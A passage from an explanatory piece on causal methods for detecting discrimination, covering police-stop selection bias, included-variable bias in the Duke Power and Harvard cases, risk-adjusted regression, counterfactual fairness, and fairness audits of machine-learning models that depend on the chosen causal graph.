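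Lazy officers are twice as likely to stop a minority civilian as a white one, while for diligent officers the ratio is 1.2. By the ratio condition described earlier, stopped minority civilians are more likely than stopped white civilians to have met a lazy officer (25% versus 17%).

The severity assumption rules this case out, because officers here would use force against 55% of the minority civilians they stop only because of race, but against 32% of those they would stop anyway. Small changes to the numbers would not alter the result. If the other three assumptions hold, the severity assumption determines the direction of the error for the controlled direct effect. It is convincing when the unrecorded factor is the seriousness of a person's behaviour, since assault is more likely than jaywalking to lead to force. It is less convincing when the unrecorded factor is the officer, because the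 most violent officers may also be the most inclined to stop people because of their race.

The corrected 39% for New York does not depend on the severity assumption, because it is a total effect among minority stops and the missing term ρw cannot be negative. Even in the example with lazy officers, the usual estimate of 0.28 is below the true effect of 0.30. The New York bounds for all recorded stops are more sensitive to the assumption. In the same example, the method behind them would give a lower bound of 0.29, which is above the true value of 0.26.

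### Which effect can the data recover?

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, warn against using the effect of race on police force among stopped people to infer its total effect across all encounters. The two effects can have opposite signs even when minority civilians are more likely, because of their race, both to be stopped and to face force.

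Suppose 90% of encounters involve white civilians. Officers stop 30% of minority civilians and use force in 50% of those stops, and they stop 20% of white civilians and use force in 40% of those stops. Assume also that whether officers would stop someone as a white civilian is unrelated to whether they would stop the same person as a minority civilian. The total effect of minority status on the use of force across all encounters is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.40, or +7 percentage points. But most recorded stops involve white civilians, and officers would not have stopped 70% of them if they had been minority civilians. Averaged over all recorded stops, the effect is −15 points. The one-way assumption excludes this example, because it requires officers to stop some white civilians whom they would not have stopped as minority civilians.

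Zhao and colleagues recommend a ratio instead, namely the risk of force in an encounter for a minority civilian divided by the risk for a white civilian:

risk ratio = (m / w) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) / (minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

In the jaywalking example, this is (0.32/0.40) × (500/200) / (1,000/1,000) = 2, the correct answer. The calculation requires the racial mix of encounters but not their total number. It still requires the reporting and comparability assumptions, but not the one-way and severity assumptions.

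In New York, police used force against stopped Black civilians at 1.29 times the rate for stopped white civilians. After adjusting for selection, Zhao and colleagues estimated ratios from 13.6 to 32.3, depending on which survey they used for the racial mix of encounters. The narrow confidence intervals greatly understate the uncertainty in these estimates. One survey covered residents of the metropolitan area and the other was national, and neither recorded whom New York officers saw. If officers patrol mainly Black neighbourhoods, Black civilians will make up a larger share of encounters than of residents. If the true Black-to-white ratio among encounters were five times the survey's, the estimate of 13.6 would fall to 2.7. Knox and colleagues are similarly sceptical of population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

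### Counting the people who were not stopped

Knox and colleagues propose using traffic cameras to fill the gap. Researchers would take a random sample of passing cars and use the number plates to find out which drivers police stopped, searched or used force against. The images and linked records would also show much of what an officer could see beforehand, including the driver's apparent race, the speed and the condition of the car. This would make the comparability assumption easier to defend, though still not certain. Shootings are too rare to study this way, so the research would have to concentrate on tickets, searches and lesser force.

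Researchers also need to know how many minority and white civilians officers encountered in each set of circumstances. In the jaywalking example, they would learn that officers stopped 500 of 1,000 minority civilians and 200 of 1,000 white ones. The total effect in all encounters would be 0.50 × 0.32 − 0.20 × 0.40, or +8 points. If the one-way assumption also held, ρ would be 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6, and the total effect among minority stops would be +16 points.

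Researchers could still only bound the total effect among all recorded stops, and they could not determine the controlled direct effect unless they also measured the suspicions and temperament that influence an officer's decisions to stop someone and to use force. They can use a camera to count the white jaywalkers whom officers let go, but not to measure how much force the officers would have used if they had stopped them.

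## Which variables should a test for discrimination hold fixed?

Recording more variables can expose a hidden confounder, but a test for discrimination should not control for all of them, because some controls remove the effect that a complaint is about. For example, when analysts compared men and women within Berkeley's departments, they excluded any effect that sex had on admission through the choice of department.

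### The diploma at Duke Power

In 1955 the Duke Power Company in North Carolina began requiring a high school diploma for certain promotions. Black employees were much less likely than white employees to have one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that the requirement was illegal, whatever the company's motive, because it had little to do with performance on the job.

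Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of white employees and 30% of Black employees had a diploma, and that the company promoted half of the diploma holders of each race and nobody else. It would then have promoted 30% of its white employees and 15% of its Black employees, but an analyst who controlled for the diploma would find no racial gap.

Holding fixed something that a test should have left free to vary produces what the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. In *Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, written for a later Supreme Court case about housing, Ayres (2014) argues that a test of Duke Power's policy should not control for the diploma. If an unjustified requirement explains much of a gap, that helps the plaintiffs, because it shows how much harm the requirement did.

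The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the change. A diploma raises the chance of promotion by 50 percentage points, and Black employees are 30 points less likely to have one, so leaving it out moves the race coefficient from zero to 0.50 × (−0.30) = −0.15, or −15 percentage points. Whether an analyst should include the diploma depends on whether it is a fair requirement, which the formula cannot determine. An analyst who leaves out a fair requirement wrongly blames the company for the gap, and one who includes an unfair requirement wrongly clears the company.

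### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two concepts of discrimination, and tests for them need different controls. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of race, sex or another protected attribute, and it requires intent. The Constitution prohibits it by public bodies, and statutes prohibit it by private ones in many settings. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a group through a policy that has no adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. It is illegal only where a statute makes it so, chiefly in employment, housing and credit. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the order left the employment statute in place.

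In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel describe how a typical disparate-impact case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that the policy affects a minority group disproportionately. In employment cases, courts often look for a minority success rate below four fifths of the white rate, and in the Duke Power example it is half the white rate. The defendant must then show that a legitimate goal justifies the policy. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another workable policy would serve the goal equally well with less disparity.

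Ayres worries mainly about missing controls in a test for disparate treatment. If a company applied its diploma rule to everyone, an analyst who ignored the rule could mistake its effects for decisions based on race. A test for disparate impact needs to control only for factors that are "plausibly business justified", so it may need fewer controls.

Too many controls can also hide intent. In redlining, lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighborhoods. An analyst who compared only applicants from the same neighborhood would find no discrimination, because lenders used neighborhood to discriminate. Grossman and colleagues think researchers often control for too much even in tests for disparate treatment, since researchers who control for a factor tacitly assume that race did not motivate decision-makers to use it.

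### Controlling for risk alone

An alternative to adjusting decision rates is to compare the outcomes of decisions. The economist Gary Becker suggested that if a lender's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the lender is probably holding minority applicants to a higher standard. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, show how this inference can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, yet its Black borrowers repay more often. The repayment rate is an average over everyone approved, so it does not show the lender's approval threshold.

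Jung and colleagues propose a method they call risk-adjusted regression, which suits decisions with a clear and measurable aim:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information, including race and sex. For a police search, risk is the chance that a search would find a weapon.
2. Compare how often the decision goes against members of each group at the same level of risk, with no other controls.
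3. Recalculate the result under different assumptions about a hidden variable that affects both the decision and the risk.

In the second step, they fit the model

log-odds of the decision = θ_group + g(risk)

where g is a curve that describes how decisions respond to risk. The coefficient θ_group is zero for white people, and for any other group it measures the gap that risk does not explain.

Race and sex belong in the first step because leaving them out can distort the estimate of risk. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex would overstate women's risk. A factor such as a diploma can explain a gap only as far as it predicts the outcome that matters. If diplomas don't predict performance at Duke Power, and nothing else distinguishes the employees, the first step assigns everyone the same expected performance and the full 15-point gap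 remains.

The first step has its own weakness, because police learn whether someone was carrying a weapon only if they search. The researchers therefore have to estimate risk from the people searched and apply the estimates to everyone else. This works if searched and unsearched people with the same recorded features are equally likely to be armed. That assumption fails if officers hear suspicious answers and don't write them down, so the method needs a third step.

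### What the method found in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. They studied the decision to frisk someone (pat down their outer clothing), which officers may do if they believe the person is armed. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers estimated risk from about a million stops in 2008 and 2009 and tested for disparities in the 1.2 million that followed.

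| Comparison | Odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 for Black and Hispanic pedestrians |
| All recorded circumstances, in an ordinary regression | About 1.2 for both |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 for Black and 1.9 for Hispanic pedestrians |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 for Black and 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians |

The ordinary regression makes the disparity look small because it controls for circumstances such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but are a poor guide to whether someone has a weapon. The risk-adjusted disparity is even larger than the raw one. An estimated 2.7% of the white people stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people, so officers following a risk-based policy would have frisked white people more often.

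A simulation shows that the two regressions measure different things. Jung and colleagues generated ten million artificial stops in which race did not affect who was frisked once the other recorded features were held fixed. In a sample of 100,000 stops, the ordinary regression correctly showed almost no disparate treatment. But the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians with the same risk, because the simulated officers relied on features that had little to do with weapons. The risk-adjusted regression estimated both ratios almost exactly.

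For the sensitivity analysis, they assumed a hidden yes-or-no factor that could be common in one racial group and rare in another, and that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Disparities against both groups remained. To judge whether tripling was enough, they deleted from the artificial data 20 variables describing the reasons for the stop, and the resulting ranges still included the true disparities. This is reassuring about hidden factors that resemble the ones on the police form, but an officer's reading of someone's answers or manner could matter more than any factor on the form.

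The New York results also depend on what counts as a legitimate aim. If frisking matters more near schools than elsewhere, a fair policy could treat people of equal risk differently. Controlling for location allows for this, but it may also hide some of the unjustified disparity. Since all the comparisons are among people police had already stopped, they do not measure discrimination in the stops themselves.

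Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked Black people more often. They frisked both groups more often than white people at every level of risk. Whether Black or Hispanic pedestrians fared worse overall depends on how an analyst weights the levels of risk, just as the apparent preference for women at Berkeley depended on how analysts weighted the departments.

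Grossman and colleagues used risk estimates to address the other legal question, whether a better policy was available. Using data on about 1.5 million stops recorded by California police in 2022, they found that searching only people whose estimated risk of carrying contraband was above a threshold could recover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. They present this as an illustration and say that proving illegal discrimination would take closer scrutiny.

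### Harvard's personal rating

Risk adjustment is much harder in university admissions, where no later event shows whether a decision was right. In 2014 the organization Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging among other things that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Both sides hired prominent economists, who had records of more than 150,000 domestic applicants for the classes of 2014 to 2019. Much of their disagreement was about one control variable.

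Harvard's admissions officers rate applicants on academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities. The personal rating is meant to reflect traits such as likeability, courage and kindness. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports ratings for "typical" applicants, a group that excludes recruited athletes and the children of alumni, donors, faculty and staff. In this group, 60% of Asian Americans and 45% of white applicants received one of the top two academic ratings, but 18% of Asian Americans and 21% of white applicants received one of the top two personal ratings.

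Peter Arcidiacono was the plaintiffs' expert, and Josh Kinsler consulted for them. Their preferred model leaves out the personal rating because they believe race influences it. They estimate that being Asian American lowers a typical applicant's chance of admission by about one percentage point. Since the admission rate was about 5%, treating these applicants as white would raise their chance of admission by about 19%. When they add the personal rating, the penalty shrinks by less than half.

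Harvard's expert, David Card, included the personal rating. In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, he called it an important factor in admissions decisions and said omitting it was unjustified. The rating carries information about essays, character and leadership that the other variables capture poorly. His estimate of the effect of being Asian American on admission was slightly negative overall, not statistically significant, and positive in three of the six years.

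The two models differed in other ways. Card kept the athletes, alumni children and other special applicants, who made up about 30% of those admitted. He analyzed each year separately and controlled for parents' occupations and applicants' intended careers. Yet Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that Card's model shows a significant penalty if one removes only the personal rating.

Either expert could have been right about the control. Suppose that a hidden quality Q, such as the strength of an applicant's essays and letters, determines the personal rating R, and that admissions officers also respond to Q directly. Each extra point of R raises the chance of admission by ten percentage points, and each extra point of Q by another five:

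admission = 10R + 5Q

Suppose Q is equal on average in both groups, but biased officers rate Asian Americans 0.2 points lower than white applicants with the same Q. This bias lowers their chance of admission by 10 × 0.2 = 2 percentage points. If an analyst compares applicants with the same rating, the Asian Americans will have a Q 0.2 higher than the white applicants, and will seem to be favored by 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. Controlling for the rating makes a penalty look like a preference because the rating is a collider here as well as a mediator.

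Suppose instead that the ratings are unbiased but Asian Americans' letters are weaker, so their Q is 0.2 lower on average. Without the rating, the analyst finds a penalty of 15 × 0.2 = 3 points, although Harvard treats equal applications equally. With the rating, the analyst finds no penalty. Adding the rating raises the estimate by three points in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from that change which case is real.

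Arcidiacono and colleagues offer further evidence that the personal rating was biased. Among applicants in the top tenth on grades and test scores, 22% of Asian Americans had a high personal rating, compared with 30% of white and 47% of African American applicants. The groups ranked in the same order on the overall rating, in which Harvard acknowledged considering race. Arcidiacono and colleagues also argue that Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded characteristics that go with a high personal rating, and so were probably not weaker on the unrecorded ones. They warn that if courts accept controlling for such a rating, an institution could discriminate by inventing one that penalizes the group it wants to keep out.

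The inference from recorded to hidden strengths is plausible, but it is the weakest part of their case. Teachers and counselors rated white applicants more favorably than Asian Americans with similar academic records, which suggests that unrecorded details in the letters could also have favored white applicants. The model predicts admissions unusually well for this kind of study, but a good fit does not show that the factors it omits are unrelated to race.

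### What the courts decided

The district court ruled for Harvard in 2019. Judge Allison Burroughs thought it reasonable to run the models with or without the personal rating, and looked at both. In her preferred version, which was mostly Card's, being Asian American had a negative effect of well under one percentage point, which was statistically significant only without the rating.

Judge Burroughs accepted that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than their other recorded characteristics would predict. In Arcidiacono's model, they had a 17.8% chance of a high rating, compared with 21.6% if race had played no part. She said that nobody had fully explained this gap and that implicit bias might account for some of it, but she thought most of it more likely came from recommendations and other material from outside Harvard. She also relied on admissions officers' testimony that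 they did not use race in the personal rating.

An appeals court upheld her findings. The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules* reports that the judges distinguished between race "being correlated with the personal rating and race influencing the personal rating". That distinction is right, but the admissions data could not show whether race influenced the rating or was only correlated with it. The courts had to rely on testimony and their own judgement of what the letters and essays probably contained. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because it openly used race to achieve diversity, so the decision did not settle which expert had chosen the right controls.

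### Which paths are unfair?

Whether admissions officers let race influence the personal rating is a question of fact, even if we can't answer it from the data. If a teacher underrates an Asian American student and Harvard relies on the letter, the student's race has also affected the decision, but facts alone don't determine whether Harvard should answer for the teacher's bias. Burroughs held that Harvard was not responsible for such effects. Someone who thinks a university should correct for unfair letters could accept her entire causal account and still disagree with that conclusion.

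Binkyte and colleagues build this judgement into the causal graph by sorting mediators into two kinds. In their hiring example, political belief can affect selection through a candidate's community service or home address. They treat community service as an "explaining" variable, which can justify a disparity, and the address as a "proxy", which cannot. They always count a direct effect of the protected attribute as discriminatory.

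They also propose that one explaining variable is enough to justify a whole path, even if the path runs through several mediators. This seems too permissive. If the personal rating is a legitimate criterion, the rule would excuse every bias that enters through the rating, including the teacher's and even the admissions officer's.

The law can treat two hiring requirements differently even when their causal graphs have the same arrows. Grossman and colleagues compare Duke Power's diploma requirement with a technology company's requirement that software engineers have a computer science degree. Each requirement excludes a larger share of Black candidates, so each graph contains the path race → credential → job. The degree plausibly teaches skills that the job needs, while the diploma did not indicate better performance. An auditor can investigate whether a credential predicts performance, but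 whether performance is an acceptable reason for a disparity is a legal question.

| Factor | Testing for disparate treatment | Testing for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Diploma at Duke Power | Hold fixed, unless the company adopted the rule in order to exclude Black employees | Leave free, because it did not predict performance |
| Computer science degree for a software engineer | Hold fixed, with the same exception | Hold fixed, as far as it predicts performance |
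| Neighborhood in redlining | Leave free, because lenders used it to discriminate | Hold fixed only as far as it predicts default |
| Harvard's personal rating | Hold fixed only if race does not influence the officers who assign it | Depends also on whether the qualities it measures justify a disparity |

### Are sex and race causes at all?

All of these choices assume that a causal graph can represent sex or race separately from its effects. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). In a causal graph, it must be possible to change one mechanism without changing the others. They argue that sex, as a social category, fails this requirement because many of its supposed effects are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a particular society.

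On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, asking how a woman would have fared if she were a man with the same history, interests and choices can be confused, because the pressures that shaped that history are part of what makes sex socially important. A rough comparison is asking what a bishop in chess would do if it moved like a rook but was still a bishop. Nobody could find out, because moving diagonally is part of what defines a bishop, not an effect of being one.

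So no causal graph is neutral. An analyst who draws an arrow from sex to department has already decided that the expectations steering women towards some fields are not part of sex itself, and may then discount them as mere choices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want analysts to argue openly about what the category means and why a practice wrongs its members. Jung and colleagues share some of this doubt. They say it may be impossible to define rigorously the effect of a largely unchangeable trait, and they claim only to measure disparities between people of equal risk.

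One reply is to change the race that the decision-maker perceives, rather than the person's race. The causal question then has a definite answer without any theory of what race is. James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed this approach in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), and Gaebler and colleagues used it to define the effect of race on prosecutors' decisions. Researchers can also apply it to hiring by sending employers matching applications under different names.

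This answers the objection for many cases of disparate treatment, though not completely. A name can suggest class or religion as well as race, and what an employer infers from it depends on the social meanings that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann emphasize. The reply also does little to answer the objection for disparate impact. If Duke Power applied its diploma rule to everyone, perceived race would have had no effect on promotions, because changing the race on an employee's form would not have changed the outcome. The harm came from unequal access to diplomas.

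The two views also lead to different conclusions about whether an auditor must get the graph right first. If the audit is about the effect of perceived race, requiring a correct graph is reasonable and fairly narrow. The auditor needs to know what the decision-maker saw and which parts of it were related to race, but need not model how race shaped the person's earlier life. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, no amount of data or expertise could produce a correct graph of sex and all its effects, because drawing it already involves deciding what counts as sex discrimination. Auditors could still compare people of equal risk, as Jung and colleagues do, but they would have to defend using risk as the standard. A hidden factor that affects both the decision and the risk could also still mislead them.

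## How does an audit of a model depend on its causal graph?

An auditor can easily rerun a model on every application with only the applicant's sex changed, which isn't possible with Berkeley's admissions committees. This test shows whether the model uses sex, but auditors usually want to know more, and the rest of an audit still depends on a causal graph.

Suppose a university trains a model on its past admissions decisions. An auditor who asks whether the model is fair to women could be asking any of three questions, and a hidden confounder affects each one differently.

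| Question | What the auditor must know | Hidden confounder that can spoil the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score change when only the sex on the application changes? | Every input to the model, and how to run it | None |
| Does sex reach the score through other inputs, such as department? | How sex affects those inputs | One that affects both the protected attribute and another input |
| Did the decisions that the model learned from discriminate? | How people made those decisions | One that affects the decisions and also the protected attribute or a mediator |

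### Changing one input by hand

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Hidden causes may connect the real characteristics in any way, but the model computes its score from the entered values alone, and the auditor sets one of them by hand. For example, preparation may influence which department a woman chooses, but it cannot influence the score once the department is entered.

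If f is the model, s the value entered for sex and R the applicant's other inputs, the average score after the change is

E[score | do(sex input = s)] = E[f(s, R)]

The average on the right covers the other inputs of all applicants, not only those whose real sex is s. This matters because inputs are often correlated. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, applied to data in which the two are always equal. The second input seems to determine the output in the data, but changing it alone has no effect. Some versions of Shapley values, a popular method of dividing a model's output among its inputs, fill in missing inputs from similar cases, so they give the ignored input half the credit in this example.

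An auditor who has only a log of past scores lacks this protection, because an input missing from the log can be a hidden confounder. Passing the audit also has a narrow meaning, because a model with no field for sex will always pass, even if another input reveals the applicant's sex almost perfectly.

### Counterfactual fairness

Early definitions of fairness for machine learning mostly did not refer to causes. "Unawareness" meant leaving the protected attribute out of the model, and "demographic parity" meant giving each group favourable predictions at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed asking what the model would have predicted for the same person if their protected attribute had been different, and everything it causes had changed accordingly.

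Let A be the attribute and X the person's other recorded characteristics, and write Ŷ(a) for the prediction the person would have received with attribute a. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

To calculate the right-hand side, the auditor infers the person's unrecorded background characteristics from the record, changes A to a′, and recalculates everything that A affects while keeping the background the same. A model that uses only variables A doesn't affect passes automatically.

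Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show how leaving out a protected attribute can create unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the model solves the problem, because the insurer can then infer how aggressively someone drives from race and colour together.

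"Counterfactual Fairness" mainly applies its method to a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades. The paper assumes that race and sex affect entrance test scores, college grades and first-year grades, so no recorded variable was safe to use as a predictor. It therefore assumes a hidden variable, knowledge, that affects all three results and is independent of race and sex. Predicting from estimated knowledge raised the typical error from 0.873 to 0.929, a fairly small loss of accuracy. The paper also found that ordinary models were not counterfactually fair with respect to race, but this finding depends on the same assumed graph, which was used to generate the alternative versions of each student.

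Counterfactual fairness therefore allows hidden variables, provided that the analyst places them correctly in the causal graph. In the law school graph, nothing unrecorded may affect both race and knowledge. More generally, Kusner and colleagues assume that no confounder links the attribute and the outcome, "as expected for demographic attributes". As noted earlier, this assumption is easier to accept for sex than for race. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must supply the causal model, and that even experiments on every variable generally could not test all of its equations.

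Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) object in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that two unfair effects can cancel out. Suppose the women at a company perform one unit better than the men on average, and each unit of performance adds one unit of pay, but a biased executive pays women one unit less for the same performance. Changing a woman's sex would then leave her pay unchanged, so the company would pass a test that checks only for such a change, even though it discriminates directly.

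They also prove that, when there are mediators, an auditor cannot generally calculate the comparison from observational records, even with the correct graph and no hidden confounders. Kusner and colleagues had a good reason to compare individuals, since an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects, as it could at Berkeley. But ruling this out requires knowing how the same person would have fared with a different attribute, and no record contains both results.

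### The Standard Fairness Model

Plečko and Bareinboim propose a simpler graph, the Standard Fairness Model, which sorts the variables into four groups:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, recorded confounders that X does not affect, such as age
- W, mediators that X may affect, such as qualifications
- Y, the outcome, which can be a human decision or a model's output

Arrows run from X and Z to W, and from X, Z and W to Y. X and Z may be associated for reasons not shown in the graph. The formulas below don't depend on how the variables within Z or within W affect one another, so the analyst doesn't have to work that out.

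The model divides the observed gap between two groups, x₀ and x₁, into causal and non-causal parts:

observed gap = P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀)

total effect = Σ_z [P(y | x₁, z) − P(y | x₀, z)] P(z)

spurious effect = observed gap − total effect

The total effect then has a direct part and an indirect part:

direct effect = Σ_z,w [P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w)] P(w | x₀, z) P(z)

indirect effect = Σ_z,w P(y | x₀, z, w) [P(w | x₁, z) − P(w | x₀, z)] P(z)

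The direct effect is the natural direct effect calculated for Berkeley, but adjusted for Z. The indirect effect is measured by changing the mediators while holding the attribute fixed. The two effects may not add up exactly to the total effect, because the attribute can change how much a mediator matters.

Plečko and Bareinboim use the example of COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. It classified non-white people as high risk nine percentage points more often than white people. If age and gender are treated as confounders and criminal records as mediators, the indirect effect accounts for about 5.3 points of the gap and the spurious effect for about 4.3, leaving almost no direct effect of race.

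These formulas all assume that no hidden confounder connects the groups of variables, except possibly X and Z. Plečko and Bareinboim work out what an auditor can still calculate if that assumption fails.

| Hidden confounder of | What the formulas still give correctly |
|---|---|
| A mediator and the outcome | The observed gap, total effect and spurious effect |
| The attribute and a mediator | The observed gap only |
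| A recorded confounder and either a mediator or the outcome | The observed gap only |
| The attribute and the outcome | The observed gap only |

In every case except the last, an auditor who splits Z or W into its separate variables may find another way to calculate the missing effects. But this works only if the more detailed graph is correct.

In a causal graph, an arrow means that one variable may affect another, though the effect could be zero. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim, because it means there is no effect. Leaving hidden confounders out of the Standard Fairness Model is therefore a strong assumption, even though the model seems to assume little because it includes so many arrows.

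### A correction that deepens the penalty

Suppose the university with two departments trains a model on its records, using only sex and department as inputs. The model learns the recorded admission rates, so it scores men at 44% and women at 47% in department 1, and men at 28% and women at 31% in department 2. The auditor treats department as a mediator and applies the formulas, with men as x₀.

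| | Auditor's result | True effect on the model's score | True effect on past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of being a woman | +3 points | +3 points | −5 points |
| Indirect effect through department | −8 points | −8 points | 0 |
| Total effect | −5 points | −5 points | −5 points |

The audit describes the model correctly. Preparation can affect the score only through department, so it does not confound department and score. But the audit is wrong about the committees, which could see how well prepared an applicant was. Preparation is a hidden confounder of department (the mediator) and the committees' decisions (the outcome), so the audit gets only the total effect right for the committees.

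Suppose the auditor reports favouritism towards women, and the university responds by giving women the same scores as men in each department. If it admits applicants at the rates the model predicts, it will admit 640 of the 2,000 women instead of 700. The committees would have admitted 800 if they had judged women as they judged men.

As calculated earlier, the women's better preparation should put them eight points ahead of the men in each department. The model puts them only three points ahead, a penalty of five points. Removing that three-point lead would raise the penalty to eight. Retraining the model without sex as an input would have the same effect, because everyone in department 1 would then score 44.75% and everyone in department 2 would score 30.25%.

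The university may still have legal or moral reasons not to use sex as an input. Because the model has no data on preparation, it gives a well-prepared woman three points more than an equally well-prepared man in the same department, and he could reasonably object. But the university can't justify the change by saying that it corrects a preference for women in past decisions.

All three universities described earlier would produce this model, because their records are identical. Equalising the scores would be the right correction at the university that preferred women by three points, but it would introduce a three-point penalty at the one that treated men and women alike.

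An auditor who knew how preparation worked could do better by basing the score on preparation, which sex does not affect. For example, the score could weight the university's overall admission rates, 57.5% for prepared applicants and 17.5% for unprepared applicants, by how likely each applicant is to be prepared. In department 1, where 80% of the women and 60% of the men are prepared, women would score 49.5% and men 41.5%. In department 2, women would score 33.5% and men 25.5%. Across both departments, men and women would each average 37.5%. This follows the approach of counterfactual fairness, but it requires the shares of prepared applicants, which the university never recorded.

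Biased collection of training data can mislead an audit in a similar way. In an example from Binkyte and colleagues, most of the data for a hiring model come from labour union records. People are more likely to join a union if they are liberal or if they get the job. Conservatives who were turned down therefore rarely appear in the data, and the employer seems to favour conservatives even if it ignores politics. The Standard Fairness Model has no variable for whether a person is included in the data, so an auditor has to consider this bias separately.

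### What happens when an arrow is missing

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) tested how much an incorrect graph matters. They generated 10,000 artificial credit applicants based on summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. In one version of the data, they made the decisions discriminate directly against women. A model trained on these data approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women.

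Kareem and Çeliktaş's measure, the Causal Harm Rate, is the share of applicants whose decision would flip if their gender changed along forbidden paths only. They treat a rate above 0.05 as a failure. The auditor chooses which paths in the graph to forbid and keeps all permitted mediators at their recorded values. Kareem and Çeliktaş audited the discriminatory version with three graphs.

| Graph used for the audit | Causal Harm Rate | 95% confidence interval |
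|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.430 | 0.419 to 0.441 |
| Arrow from gender to approval omitted | 0.012 | 0.008 to 0.018 |
| One false arrow added | 0.445 | 0.434 to 0.456 |

Without the arrow from gender to approval, the measured harm almost disappears and the model passes easily. The model's rate is the same as in a version of the data with no discrimination built in. The confidence interval is very narrow because it reflects only the random variation in the calculation and does not account for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

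The false arrow made little difference, probably because one could tell from the data that the effect it allowed was small. But this is one arrow in one artificial example, and extra arrows can be harmful. For instance, an arrow from sex to a variable makes that variable a mediator, which changes what the auditor holds fixed.

If the model took gender as an input, an auditor could have found gender's direct effect without a graph by changing gender and rerunning the model. Leaving the arrow out of the graph is dangerous because the audit calculates harm only along the paths someone drew.

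Kareem and Çeliktaş also added a yes-or-no hidden confounder to the discriminatory version and recalculated the harm at four confounder strengths from 0 to 1.5. Even at the highest strength, the lower end of the confidence interval was about 0.21, far above 0.05. They repeated the test on 1,000 records from a German credit dataset, where the harm rate was 0.204 and the lower end never fell below 0.172.

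They conclude that the finding of discrimination withstands modest hidden confounding, which is reasonable for these cases. But both analyses used a graph that contained the forbidden arrow. Changing the strength of a confounder changes how much of an association the audit attributes to that arrow. If the graph lacks the arrow, the audit can't attribute any of the association to it, whatever the confounder's strength. Neither the main analysis nor the German one shows what would have happened with the arrow removed.

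The tests also began with a substantial measured harm, which this kind of confounder did not hide. Their results don't establish whether a confounder could make a fair process look unfair, or make a penalty look like a preference, as preparation does in the two-department example.

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between doubts about hidden confounders, doubts about the direction of arrows, and disagreement about which paths are acceptable. It warns that a missing arrow can make a mechanism "analytically invisible". An audit that finds no unfairness under one graph therefore does not prove that the system is fair.

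### Tools that automate the audit

Software can now do much of this analysis. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a tool based on the Standard Fairness Model. The user uploads a dataset and names the outcome, the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind calculates the effects, and a language model writes a report on them. The tool assumes that no hidden confounder connects the groups of variables.

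Two of its examples, both about the effect of gender on income in the same American census data, show how much depends on the user's choices.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Family relationship and native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours and occupation |
| Observed gap against women | About 19 points | About 17 points |
| Direct effect against women | About 16 points | About −0.5 points |

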